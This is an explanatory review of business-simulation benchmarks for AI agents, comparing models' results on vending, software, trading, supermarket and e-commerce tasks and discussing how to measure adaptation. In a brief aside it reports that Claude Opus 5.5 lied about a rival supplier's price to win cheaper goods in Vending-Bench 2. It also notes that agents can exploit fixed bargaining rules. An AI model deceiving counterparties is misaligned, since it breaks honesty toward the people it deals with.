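Andon Labs estimated this amount, and no person has earned it. The estimate started with the most profitable product that agents had found in early runs, a family-size bag of Doritos. It assumed that a good negotiator could get the bags for half the price, and that a good player would need about two months to work out the best way to stock the machine. This gave a profit of $206 a day for 302 days, or $62,212. Adding the starting $500 brings the total close to $63,000.

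The $63,000 estimate depends heavily on halving the purchase price, and nobody has shown that the simulated suppliers would regularly agree to that. But the agent is not limited to snacks, so someone who found a more valuable product could earn more. The figure is better understood as what someone who knows the simulator well thinks is possible than as a measure of human performance. The one person who tried the first version did worse than the average Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, although that game was shorter and the player had no practice.

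By September, the record among Western models had risen at a nearly steady rate of about $822 a month. At that rate, getting from Gemini 4 Carbon's score to $63,000 would take nearly five years. This forecast is unreliable, since a model that learned to bargain much better could close much of the gap at once.

### Twenty machines instead of one

In AutoVend, which Shi and colleagues released in October 2026, the agent buys from a catalogue of 1,372 products with set costs, so it cannot bargain or save money by finding a cheaper supplier. Its success depends on choosing the right products and getting them to the right place. The agent starts with ¥40,000 and no stock, and runs 20 machines for 180 days at worksites, campuses, offices, and residential and commercial sites.

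Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and customers can't buy anything until staff have carried it to a machine. Each visit costs ¥35 per machine per day, however many items the staff add. A machine holds up to 200 items. Products expire 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse, and the agent is fined ¥1,000 for each expired item it sells. It also pays rent of ¥4 a day for each machine and ¥0.03 a day for each item in the warehouse. Unlike Vending-Bench 2, AutoVend counts unexpired stock at cost in the final score, so the agent doesn't need to sell everything before the end.

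A product attracts fewer customers if it costs more, if the machine looks empty, or if fewer than five units are on display. The simulator adds up the attraction of everything in the machine and sets the average number of purchases, before random variation, to

U × W / (U + W),

where W is the total attraction and U is the weight that customers give to buying nothing. If W rises from U to 2U, purchases rise from U/2 to 2U/3, or by a third. Better-stocked shelves bring in more customers, then, but with diminishing returns.

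Shi and colleagues built this model from six months of sales at 99 real machines, a total of 220,128 items. In a separate eight-week test period, simulated sales came within 0.7% of the real total. The model was much less accurate for weekly sales at individual machines, where its errors added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for repeating each machine's average from the previous four weeks. Shi and colleagues set the profit margins and the effects of price and weather themselves instead of deriving them from the sales data, so the simulation is more realistic about which products sell than about how to price them.

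Five agents were compared with a reference policy, a program that uses standard inventory formulas. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days and weighs the cost of running out against the cost of having too much. For example, if a missed sale loses ¥4 and a leftover item costs ¥1, the usual formula sets stock high enough to meet demand 80% of the time. The program restocks once a week, picks products by their past sales and tries out small price changes. It uses only information available to the agents.

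| | Final net assets | Shelf space filled | Stock wasted | Estimated profit lost to poor pricing, per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | ¥309,350 | 89% | 0.60% | ¥30.18 |
| Reference policy | ¥210,970 | 65% | 0.17% | ¥4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ¥148,430 | 61% | 0.27% | ¥2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | ¥133,920 | 82% | 1.85% | ¥4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | ¥103,040 | 32% | 0.16% | ¥1.32 |
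| Kimi K3 | ¥91,520 | 42% | 0.60% | ¥3.29 |

Every agent made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the ordinary inventory program, and it did so in all three of its runs. The other four models failed to beat it in any of their twelve runs. This is good evidence that such a program is hard to beat, but not that it beats the best AI. Two of the five models are fast, cheap versions, and the comparison leaves out Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. All the agents' runs also used the same seed.

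The other columns show that a single measure of good management can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least and had the smallest pricing losses, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days, which left it with less stock to waste or misprice. GPT-6.1 Sol had by far the largest pricing losses, an estimated total of about ¥109,000 over 20 machines and 180 days. That is more than Sonnet's entire final assets, but GPT-6.1 Sol still won easily because it kept its machines full of products people wanted.

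GPT-6.1 Sol's assets grew 2.9 times as much as DeepSeek's, but its runs cost about 80 times as much. Based on the published ratios, a run cost roughly $240 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $3 with DeepSeek.

The logs contain some very ordinary mistakes:

- A DeepSeek agent paid ¥35 to visit a campus machine that had earned ¥5.14 since the previous day's visit, and added four items.
- A Kimi agent kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, including one that hadn't sold in weeks and of which it already had 2,158 units in the warehouse.
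- A GLM agent tried to send out four units of a product when only three were left. It corrected the order, then made the same four impossible requests five days later.

The GLM case is the most informative of these because the agent understood the error message and fixed the problem but didn't change the routine that had caused it. The agents in general showed little sign of learning to run their business better. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the run (days 136 to 165) than early in it (days 16 to 45). Shi and colleagues point out that conditions also changed between the two periods, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse.

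### Does one model lead everywhere?

Good results in one simulated business don't guarantee good results in another. The benchmark *EcoGym* (2026) tested eleven models on three businesses: a vending operation, freelance work, and an online platform that needed to attract daily users. No model came first in all three. Those models are older than the current leaders, but the result is a reason not to choose an agent for freelance work by its place on a vending leaderboard.

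## Do agents adapt when demand changes?

In the first Vending-Bench, the rules of demand stay the same throughout a run, so an agent that finds good prices in February can keep using them, adjusting only for season and weather. CEO-Bench, Business Arena and RetailBench change demand or cost conditions during a run, and most agents lose money in all three. An agent can lose money in a changing market for reasons unrelated to the change, so these losses alone do not mean that the agents failed to adapt.

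### Comparing runs with and without the change

To isolate the effect of a change, an evaluator can run an agent twice on the same seed, once with the change and once without it. The difference between the two results is what the change cost the agent. Some of that cost would fall on any business, however well run, so the evaluator also runs a reference policy both ways and subtracts its loss:

extra loss = (agent without change − agent with change) − (reference without change − reference with change).

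In an invented example, an agent ends with 9,000 if demand stays the same and 6,000 if it shifts, while the reference policy ends with 10,000 and 8,000. The agent loses 3,000 to the shift and the reference policy loses 2,000, so the agent's extra loss is 1,000. The agent finishes 2,000 behind the reference policy when demand shifts, but it is already 1,000 behind when demand stays the same, so looking only at the runs with the shift could make its adaptation seem worse than it is.

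What the 1,000 means depends on the reference policy. If the policy never reacts, the shift hurt the agent more than it hurt a program that ignored the shift, perhaps because the agent overreacted or had more money tied up in the wrong goods. If the policy adapts well, the 1,000 measures how far the agent falls short of good adaptation.

A small extra loss doesn't prove that an agent adapted, either. Suppose another agent leaves its money in the bank and ends with 5,000 in both runs. Its extra loss is −2,000, the best result so far, even though it did no business. The final balances therefore need to appear next to the extra loss, and each should be an average over several runs.

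None of the three evaluations reports all four results. CEO-Bench comes closest. It reports runs of one agent with and without a competitor, but no matching runs of a reference policy.

### A software company in a moving market

CEO-Bench puts the agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent uses 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, pay for product development and server capacity, and negotiate with large clients.

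The simulated customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a minimum quality for every price and subscribes if the product meets it. On each monthly billing date, the customer checks again and cancels if no plan is good enough. The agent never sees these minimums or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer both from sales, cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network.

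Three things change demand during the run. Customers' price sensitivity and quality expectations drift, faster in some groups than in others. The economy expands and contracts, which affects how much customers will pay and how many seats companies buy. The agent sees only delayed averages of the economic index. The programmed competitor raises the quality customers expect, at irregular intervals and by larger amounts as the run goes on.

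Chen and colleagues set the size of each increase to

max(B, u × H),

where B is a random jump, H is the quality the agent has added through general development that the competitor hasn't yet matched, and u is a random fraction between 0.2 and 0.5. If, to use invented numbers, B is 1 point, H is 6 and u is 0.4, expectations rise by 2.4 points. Development aimed at a single customer group is harder to copy, so it gives a more lasting advantage.

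The effects take time to appear. Suppose a customer requires a quality of 50 at the current price and the product scores 51. The 2.4-point increase raises the requirement to 52.4, so the product is no longer good enough, but the customer cancels only on the next billing date, up to 30 days later. The agent therefore sees cancellations rise gradually over a month, which could also result from a price increase, an overloaded server or a weak economy.

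### Most agents lose money, and a fixed program wins

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three models finished above $1 million in any run, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

| | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
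| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

The best runs overstate how well the models perform, as GPT-5.6 Sol's two bankruptcies around day 190 suggest. Fable 5's result also needs qualifying, since Chen and colleagues note on their June project page that one of its runs stopped because the model refused a request, and that Opus 4.8 sometimes stood in for it in the other two. All these models are older than the current leaders, which may do better.

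The program at the top of the table hardly adapts. It sets its prices on the first day and never changes them. It picks one customer group and spends $6,000 a day on development for that group. From day 20, it also spends $750 a day on advertising to them. Each week it adjusts server capacity to recent use, and its support budget grows with the number of customers. It does no market research and ignores social media.

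A fixed plan can evidently do well in a changing market if the changes don't hurt it much. This one probably benefits from steady spending on development that the competitor has trouble copying. But Chen and colleagues chose the program as the best of 24 versions on the same seed that the agents faced. It also looks up the best advertising channel in the simulator's own table, while agents have to work it out from sales data. Its score shows that a simple plan could do well in this market, but someone starting the company on day one would not have known which plan.

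Chen and colleagues also estimate that a company could end with about $2.2 billion, which would put Fable 5's best run at 0.6% of what is possible. They add up the revenue from every customer group at the highest price each would accept, subtract costs, and multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for friction. This estimate is a poor benchmark because it doesn't account for whether the company could pay its bills along the way. Development for individual groups alone would cost $424 million, or about $850,000 a day over 500 days, and the company starts with $1 million.

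An agent can also finish with a lot of cash after losing all its customers. In its best run, the Opus 4.8 agent built up a large customer base, lost all of it around the middle of the simulation and kept most of its cash. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. An agent with no customers can't lose any more when demand shifts again, so its final balance doesn't measure how it would have coped. Of the three most successful agents, only Fable 5 still had customers in the final week.

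### Removing the competitor and shortening the run

Chen and colleagues tested how much the competitor matters by running an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several easier versions of the market. In some, the competitor copied a smaller share of the agent's improvements. In another, it made only its preset jumps, and in the last there was no competitor. Sonnet generally did better as the competitor got weaker, and much better without one.

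Chen and colleagues conclude that the changing environment is crucial to the task's difficulty, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that this competitor makes the market harder for Sonnet. The competitor only raises customers' expectations, so any company would earn more without it, including one that adapts perfectly. In the invented example above, the experiment measures the equivalent of the agent's 3,000 but not the reference policy's 2,000. Running the rule-based program without the competitor would provide the missing measurement and cost almost nothing, since the program makes no calls to a language model.

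In another test, the simulation ran for 50 days instead of 500, and agents had to maximize their cash by the end. No evaluated model finished with more cash than it started with. The long horizon therefore can't be the only reason for agents' poor results, because they struggle well before a year of discarded messages and old mistakes can build up.

It is less clear that the agents played the short game badly. A new subscription company has to spend before it earns, and 50 days leave little time to recover the cost of winning customers who pay monthly. Fable 5's best 500-day run was down to about $626,000 on day 30 and still ended with $12.6 million. Without a reference policy for the short game, it is hard to tell whether a balance slightly below $1 million after 50 days is close to the best possible result or a poor one.

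### Seasons, tariffs and rumours

Business Arena changes the market in more ways, and some of the changes are false alarms. The agent runs a shop that buys goods from suppliers and sells them to business customers in several countries, competing with 60 scripted sellers. It starts with $80,000 and trades for 30 simulated days that represent a whole year, so festivals and seasons pass quickly. The shop pays $200 a day in overhead plus a charge on unsold stock. Pan and colleagues based the products, prices and delivery times on real Alibaba.com listings.

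Some signs of changing demand are harder to interpret than others. A calendar lists festivals such as Singles' Day and Black Friday. Search trend data arrives late, so the agent has to work out whether interest is still rising. The hardest signs to interpret are reports of coming market events, some of which are false. The agent can usually identify the false ones by checking other public information before it buys stock. Tariffs can also rise suddenly, by amounts modelled on past changes between the United States and China, so a product that was profitable in the US may then sell at a loss.

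Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each in the same simulated world. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average final net worth, $188,488, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $168,867 and Claude Fable 5 with $164,204. Their margins of error overlap, so the order of these three is uncertain. MiniMax M2.5 came last with $20,856. Overall, 51% of runs lost money, and only four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5) kept at least their starting capital in all ten runs.

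Poor adaptation is only one possible cause of a low score. Agents pay fines for trading without the required permits, and the fines increase with each violation up to the fifth. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged $39,650 in fines and ended with $40,804. Without the fines, it would have ended with roughly its starting capital.

Pan and colleagues used their expert-designed trading strategies to estimate how much money could be made in the market. The best strategy starts by buying small amounts of many products. It estimates demand for each product in each country, updates those estimates after every round of sales, and moves money towards whatever is selling profitably. It ended with $436,195, more than twice the best model's average. It bought 52 different products, while the agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol bought seven or eight.

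A strategy actually achieved the $436,195 result, unlike the $2.2 billion in CEO-Bench, so the best possible result is at least that high. But the figure depends on one unusually good design. The second-best strategy made $260,000, and the other four that Pan and colleagues describe made between $127,000 and $170,000, less than Gemini 3.1 Pro's average.

### What is it worth to respond to a change?

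A simulator can reward odd tricks that would fail in a real business. To check for this, Pan and colleagues tested nine parts of the arena one at a time. They kept each part in the simulation and compared a competent scripted policy with others that ignored or misused that part, on the same seeds. They call these tests ablations, although the term usually means removing a part of a system. The table gives average final net worth in five of them.

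| What the policy must handle | Competent | Neglect | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing products | $144,069 | $65,816 (buys in bulk without looking at demand) | $80,433 (buys only the cheapest) |
| Pricing | $144,069 | $35,697 (prices near purchase cost) | $93,806 (extreme markup) |
| Shipping and tariffs | $99,899 | about $74,000 (does not choose routes) | $70,267 (focuses on the US, ignores tariffs) |
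| Market events | $115,791 | $91,883 (ignores them) | $109,183 (acts on every rumour) |
| Sudden incidents | $106,693 | $103,106 (ignores them) | $74,264 (chases misleading signals) |

The competent policy wins in every row. This is good evidence that the arena rewards sensible behavior and penalizes the shortcuts its designers thought of, though an agent might still find one they missed.

The rows also suggest that adaptation contributes less to the final score than choosing and pricing products well. Good product choice is worth about $64,000 more than the better of the two bad policies, and good pricing about $50,000. Both skills would matter even in a market that never changed. Acting on real market events is worth about $24,000 compared with ignoring them, and responding to sudden incidents only $3,600. These amounts come from simple scripted policies, and a more skilful trader might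 gain more from each event. Even so, an agent could do very well in Business Arena by choosing and pricing products carefully while responding to news only moderately well.

In this market, acting on false rumours cost less than ignoring events. The policy that acted on everything put 35% of its event money into a false rumour, but it finished only $6,600 behind the policy that checked first and well ahead of the one that ignored events.

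An effect of $6,600 would be very hard to detect in the AI agents. Even GPT-5.5, the most consistent of the 15 models, had a standard deviation of $18,816 in final net worth between runs in the same world. Measuring a $6,600 difference would take roughly 60 runs with the rumour and 60 without it. The paired method therefore works best with large changes, or with agents that are cheap to run many times.

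### What agents miss in a supermarket

RetailBench gives the agent a supermarket with 30,000 in cash, a daily rent of 600 and shelf space for 40 products. Zhang and colleagues based demand on real sales records from the Dominick's grocery chain. Demand changes with the seasons, customer reviews and the news. The agent receives 20 news items a day, about 90% of which have no effect on the store.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models and report the best run of each. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the store open for all 180 days, and both lost money. GPT-5.5 ended with a net worth of 24,351 and DeepSeek with 10,121, while the oracle policy ended with 131,510.

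The oracle stocks the two historically most profitable products in each of 20 categories. Every day it sets each price to the one that earned the most in the past and buys from the supplier with the best quality. It then adjusts its orders to between half and twice the usual amount, depending on the news. The agents cannot see two of the inputs it uses, the quality of each supplier and the true effect of each news item.

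Much of the oracle's routine doesn't need that hidden information. Agents can see which products are selling and which are running out, but they often did nothing about them. For each day, Zhang and colleagues list the ten best-selling products and any that ran out, then check whether the agent had ordered or repriced them that day or in the previous three days. DeepSeek V4 Pro had done neither for 33% of them, the lowest share of any model. The worst agent missed 88%, and the oracle missed none. An agent that rarely looks at a product won't notice when demand for it changes.

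The agents dealt with fewer than eight products a day, compared with the oracle's 38. This comparison favors the oracle because it sets the price of nearly every product every day, and each setting counts as an action even if the price stays the same. A manager who left good prices alone would score lower, even if they ran the store equally well.

Agents could look at the right information and still make poor decisions. GPT-5.5 checked all the relevant records before 97% of its orders and price changes, yet its prices were on average 18% away from the most profitable price in past sales, compared with 2% for the oracle. Across all models, agents chose the cheapest supplier for 56% of order lines and the best one for 22%. Supplier quality is hidden, but return rates and customer ratings give clues to it. GPT-5.5's customers returned 6.5% of what they bought, and the oracle's returned 2%.

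The oracle's extra information accounts for an unknown share of the gap in net worth. Zhang and colleagues could measure that share by running the oracle's routine with return rates instead of true supplier quality, and without telling it the hidden effects of the news. They also have no runs without news, so the results don't separate failing to adapt from running a supermarket badly regardless of the news.

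### Looking at behavior instead of money

The agents' behavior might be better evidence of adaptation than their final wealth, which reflects many other things. Every week, Chen and colleagues asked each agent to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. The two stronger models also put more of their advertising money into the channel that worked best for each customer group. They used the word "if" more often in their notes, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of planning for different outcomes.

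These measures separate Fable 5 from the three weaker models, but those models went bankrupt in every run, so almost any measure of competence would do the same. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second. Counting the word "if" is also a very rough measure, since an agent can write many contingencies and act on none of them.

The published forecast errors cover only the first four weeks, before most of the drift. They mainly show whether an agent understands its own costs and income. Forecasts over the whole run would be more useful. If an agent's errors grew after the competitor acted and then shrank again, the agent had probably noticed the change and learned from it.

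An agent with a large bank balance and little business left can also forecast its cash accurately without understanding its customers. On day 469 of its best run, the Fable 5 agent had $12.59 million and predicted in its central scenario that it would end with $12.60 million. It ended with $12.63 million, so the forecast was off by only 0.2%. But it had predicted a gain of about $16,000 over the last month, and the actual gain was about $43,000.

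The agents' notes and plans show more about how their strategies changed. Fable 5 kept revising its plan until late in the run. Opus 4.8 tried many things early on and became passive once it had built up cash, while Opus 4.7 soon settled on cutting costs and waiting. The rule-based program earned more than Fable 5 while revising only its server capacity and support budget, so Fable 5's revisions may not explain its success.

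An agent can also write that it needs to fix a problem and then do nothing about it. In one Business Arena run, DeepSeek V4 Pro received a warning that it was trading without a permit and noted that it had to fix this, but it never applied for one. It went on to commit 34 violations and pay $80,000 in fines, an amount equal to its starting capital.

Pan and colleagues therefore also measure actions, including how often an agent refreshes information that may have changed, such as tariffs and market conditions. The rate was 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 15% for most of the weaker models. Models that check more often tend to earn more, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 across the 15 models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average profit, although its rate was only 10%. It had written a pricing program that used current tariffs, shipping costs and competitors' prices, so the number of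 checks may be a poor measure of how well an agent uses what it finds.

The most direct evidence comes from tracing a single decision to its result. After one tariff increase, an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate and stopped selling to the US. It later resumed on terms that made the buyer pay the tariff, and earned $2,136 on the resulting order. After the same increase, an agent built on MiniMax M2.5 resumed sales without checking the rate and lost $34 on its order. The first agent clearly adapted and the second did not, but one order from each doesn't show how often either model would repeat its behavior.

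An evaluator could use Business Arena to combine this kind of evidence with the paired method. Business Arena can save a run, including the market, the agent's files and the recent history the model sees, and continue it in several copies. The evaluator could save a run just before a tariff increase and apply the increase to only half the copies. All the copies would start with the same stock, cash and plans, which removes the differences that build up between separate runs before the change.

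Pan and colleagues have so far used the feature to search for better runs. They repeatedly copied a run by Qwen 3.8 Max Preview, let the copies continue, and kept the most promising ones. Choosing among the copies every five days led to a final net worth of $108,878. Choosing every day led to only $93,111, about the same as the best of six ordinary runs. The likely explanation is that buying stock looks bad on the day and pays off later, though this was a single experiment. Scoring an agent one day after a tariff increase would probably favor the wrong responses for the same reason.

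## How do agents cope when suppliers cheat, deliver late or fail?

A bad supplier hurts only the agents that buy from it, unlike a new tariff, which affects every seller in a market. Suppliers can fail an agent in four ways, each of which tests a different skill. If a supplier overcharges, the agent has to bargain, compare quotes and remember what it paid last time. If a supplier commits fraud, for example by sending 65 units when the agent paid for 100, the agent has to check the delivery against the order and stop buying from that supplier. Late deliveries test whether the agent keeps enough stock to keep selling while it waits. When a supplier closes, the agent has to find another and agree on a price before it runs out of goods.

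### What a backup supplier costs

An agent can prepare for a supplier's closure by keeping a second supplier, but the second usually charges more. In an invented example, a shop sells 20 units a day at a profit of ¥15 each, or ¥300 a day. Its backup supplier charges ¥2 more per unit than its main one. To keep the relationship going, the shop buys a tenth of its stock, or 2 units a day, from the backup, which costs an extra 2 × ¥2 × 365 = ¥1,460 a year.

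If the main supplier closes, a shop without a backup is out of stock for 12 days while it finds a new supplier and waits for the goods, and it loses ¥3,600. A shop with a backup is out of stock for 4 days and loses ¥1,200. The backup saves ¥2,400 if there is a closure but costs ¥1,460 a year, so it is worth having only if the chance of a closure that year is above 1,460 / 2,400, or about 61%.

The shop could instead hold eight more days of stock (160 units). At ¥0.05 per unit per day, storage would cost ¥2,920 a year, twice as much as the backup, but the extra stock would also protect the shop if a storm delayed both suppliers at once. With these numbers, a sensible agent might do neither and accept occasionally running out. An evaluator who counted only days without stock would mark that agent down for a good decision.

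### A market in which a quarter of the suppliers cheat

E-Commerce Bench includes all four kinds of failure. Fan and colleagues simulated a year with 6,886 products, taken from Alibaba's shopping platforms, and 576 suppliers, of which 424 are honest and 152 run a scam. The agent pays a supplier in full as soon as they agree on a price, but must wait nine days after shipping an order to withdraw the customer's money. It goes bankrupt if its bank balance stays negative for ten days in a row.

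| Scam | Suppliers | What the supplier does | Clue for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fee | 31 | Refuses to sell until the agent pays ¥1,000, then gives no discount | The demand for a fee |
| Future discount | 31 | Overcharges now and promises a low price next time | The next quote is no lower |
| False urgency | 30 | Invents deadlines and rival buyers to discourage bargaining | The pressure itself |
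| Short delivery | 30 | Sends 60–70% of the goods | The quantity in the arrival notice |
| Defective goods | 30 | Sends goods that customers return at least 40% of the time | Returns, three to seven days after shipping |

In the first three scams, suppliers inflate the lowest price they will accept by an average of 22% across product categories. They also make smaller concessions, lowering their quotes by 0.8% to 1.7% of the market price at a time, compared with 3.9% to 9.9% for honest suppliers. Suppliers that send too little or send defective goods bargain much like honest suppliers, so the agent learns of the problem only after paying.

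The suppliers' email addresses also contain an accidental clue. Each address includes an identification number, and within every category the honest suppliers have the lower numbers. An agent that noticed this could avoid every scam. The models probably didn't use it, since they contacted fraudulent suppliers roughly in proportion to those suppliers' share of the list.

### How the bargaining engine works

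A fixed set of rules makes every decision about price, and a language model only words the reply. Each supplier has a hidden lowest price for each product and opens about halfway between that and the market price. For one health product, the market price is ¥199.75, the opening quote is ¥149.81 and an honest supplier's lowest price is ¥101.27. When the agent makes an offer, the rules proceed in this order:

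1. If the offer is at or above the lowest price, the supplier may accept it. The chance rises with the offer and with the number of rounds.
2. If the offer is below the lowest price, the supplier may walk away, but not before the fifth round.
3. If neither happens, the supplier lowers its quote by a share of the remaining gap:

new quote = old quote − share × (old quote − lowest price).

With a share of 30%, the quote falls from ¥149.81 to ¥135.25 and then to ¥125.06, ignoring a small random variation. The share shrinks if the agent has been raising its own offers quickly. Under the published formula, the toughest honest suppliers would make no systematic concessions to an agent that raised its offer for this product by ¥14 or more each round.

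The language model then writes a message conveying the decision. The agent cannot talk the model into a discount, because the software would refuse a deal at a misstated price. The rules' random draws depend only on the supplier, the product and how many times the two sides have bargained over it before, so the same series of offers always leads to the same decisions.

### The top earner was among the worst at avoiding fraud

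Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each, and the table shows nine of them. All 18 are older than the current leaders. An agent's bargaining score is 1 if it paid honest suppliers their lowest price and 0 if it paid the market price. Accepting every opening quote would give 0.5. A lower repeat-price ratio (explained in the discussion of repeat orders below) is better.

| Model | Average final assets | Share of purchases from fraudulent suppliers | Bargaining score | Repeat-price ratio |
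|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 18.5% | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 3.5% | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 16.6% | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 5.4% | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 6.1% | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GLM 5.2 (high effort) | ¥301,000 | 2.0% | 0.69 | 1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.1% | 0.81 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | ¥190,000 | 2.1% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
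| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 20.1% | 0.63 | 1.86 |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th of 18 on fraud avoidance, spending an average of ¥689,000 a year with fraudulent suppliers. Most of that money still bought usable goods. An agent that pays ¥101.27 a unit and receives 65% of its order pays about ¥156 for each unit delivered, so it can still profit at a market price of ¥199.75. The fraud score therefore measures how much an agent spends with dishonest suppliers, which is more than it loses to them.

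Claude Opus 4.7 placed only one order with a fraudulent supplier in five years of trading, but it also placed far fewer orders overall, 74 a year compared with 282 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It ordered from 4% of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted, while GPT-5.6 Sol ordered from 32%. The logs don't show whether Opus recognized the fraud or stopped writing to those suppliers for other reasons. The ranking of models on fraud is also rough, because for 15 of the 18 models the share varied between runs by more than its average.

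The agents were good at spotting the crudest scam, a membership fee, which they paid only three times in 90 runs. More than half of the money they paid fraudulent suppliers went to those selling defective goods.

Ten runs ended in bankruptcy, usually because the agent bought stock it never sold, and rarely because of fraud. In one of these runs, a Qwen3.5-Plus agent opened four shops on the first day and spent about three-fifths of its money on stock in January. Half of its 24 orders went to fraudulent suppliers, which made things worse, but by May it was also paying over ¥400 a day to store unsold goods.

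### Buying again from a supplier that cheated

Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a product that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. This figure overstates how often agents ignored a warning, because it includes each first purchase and any reorder the agent placed before the problem was visible.

In October of one GPT-5.5 run, the agent paid for 150 packs of ibuprofen but received only 103. The arrival notice gave the quantity, but the agent never compared it with the order. It placed 17 orders that year with suppliers that deliver less than was ordered.

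The other supplier sold defective phones. The agent bought 12 in July and checked the return records before reordering in August. They showed four sold and none returned, so it bought 20 more at a higher price. Ten days later, customers were returning half of the phones sold from the first batch. The agent had checked the right records but reordered before the returns came in.

Agents didn't seem to become more careful with experience. For 17 of the 18 models, a larger share of deals were with fraudulent suppliers in the second half of the run than in the first.

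### Paying more for the same goods

An honest supplier's lowest price stays the same all year, so a supplier that has sold to an agent at ¥103 can do so again. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases to see whether agents made use of this. They measured how far each price exceeded the lowest the agent had already paid that supplier for that product. They then divided the average gap by the average expected if the same prices had come in random order. A ratio below 1 suggests that the agent bargained prices down over time.

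Sixteen of the 18 models scored above 1, so they showed no clear sign of bargaining down the price of repeat purchases. For 15 of those 16, prices rose by more than chance would explain. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.92, which could be luck. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview clearly improved, and it comes from the same Alibaba team that built the benchmark. The team has published its code, so others can check the result.

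Agents may have paid more on repeat orders because they forgot the old price, since harnesses delete old negotiations and agents made little use of their notes. But some agents remembered the old price and still paid more. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent reminded a supplier that its last order had cost ¥103.11 a unit, then raised its offer to ¥110 and settled at ¥116.74. It would probably have done better to repeat ¥103.11. Under the published formula, the most common type of honest supplier has about a 45% chance of accepting ¥103.11 in the third round, and a higher chance in each later round.

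The ratio may also exaggerate the problem, because agents may prefer to return to suppliers that happened to give them a good first price. Later prices from those suppliers would then tend to be higher even if the agents bargained just as well. Shuffling the prices doesn't correct for this.

### Should a language model play the supplier?

A supplier played by a language model, as in Vending-Bench 2, can respond to anything the agent proposes. It could lower its price for a larger order or faster payment even if the designers planned for neither. Fan and colleagues object that such a supplier's prices vary between runs and that a persuasive agent can talk it into selling below cost. The supplier may also reward an agent for promising large future orders that it never places.

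The fixed pricing formulas in E-Commerce Bench take no account of order size, payment terms or competing quotes. Claude Opus 5.5 got cheaper soda in Vending-Bench 2 by lying about a rival supplier's price, but in E-Commerce Bench a rival's quote would have made no difference, whether real or invented. In the negotiation that ended at ¥116.74, the agent offered immediate payment and continuing orders. A real wholesaler would probably value both, but neither affected the price.

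Agents can also exploit fixed rules. An honest supplier in E-Commerce Bench never walks away from an offer above its lowest price, so an agent can repeat the same offer until the supplier accepts, whereas a real wholesaler would lose patience. Runs still vary somewhat because the language model writes the sales talk, which contains important clues to the scams that inflate prices.

Suppliers that follow fixed rules are well suited to comparing models, because an agent's bargaining results then depend on its offers and not on how easily the supplier's model is fooled. They are a weaker guide to how well an agent would negotiate with people. Fan and colleagues report no experiment in which the same agents face both rule-based and model-played suppliers, so it is unclear how much the choice affects the ranking.

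### Late deliveries and closures

Some events in E-Commerce Bench delay deliveries. From May 20 to 24, for example, a shutdown at a logistics hub makes new orders take five times as long to arrive. The agent learns of an event only on the day it starts, so it can't stock up in advance. But the delay affects only orders placed during the event, so waiting to order can get goods sooner. If delivery normally takes four days, goods ordered on May 20 arrive on June 9, while goods ordered on May 25 arrive on May 29.

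Suppliers close after filling a hidden number of orders, between 10 and 20, so an agent that relies on one supplier will eventually lose it. GPT-5.6 Sol placed 282 orders a year, so it needed at least 15 suppliers. Closures are still fairly mild, because every category has at least seven honest suppliers, and all of them have the same lowest price for a given product. An agent that has noted the best price it has obtained can aim for that price with the next supplier.

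There is very little evidence here about how well agents recover when a supplier closes. Fan and colleagues counted 192 supplier closures in 90 runs, but they don't report how long agents took to find a replacement or how many sales they lost. Suppliers also close in Vending-Bench 2, but an agent's final bank balance doesn't show how much of the result was due to a closure.

To measure recovery, an evaluator could run the agent twice, close a supplier in only one of the runs, and count the days until sales in the two runs match again. The evaluator would need to set the closure date, because in E-Commerce Bench that date depends on how often the agent orders.

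### Shortages that buyers cause themselves

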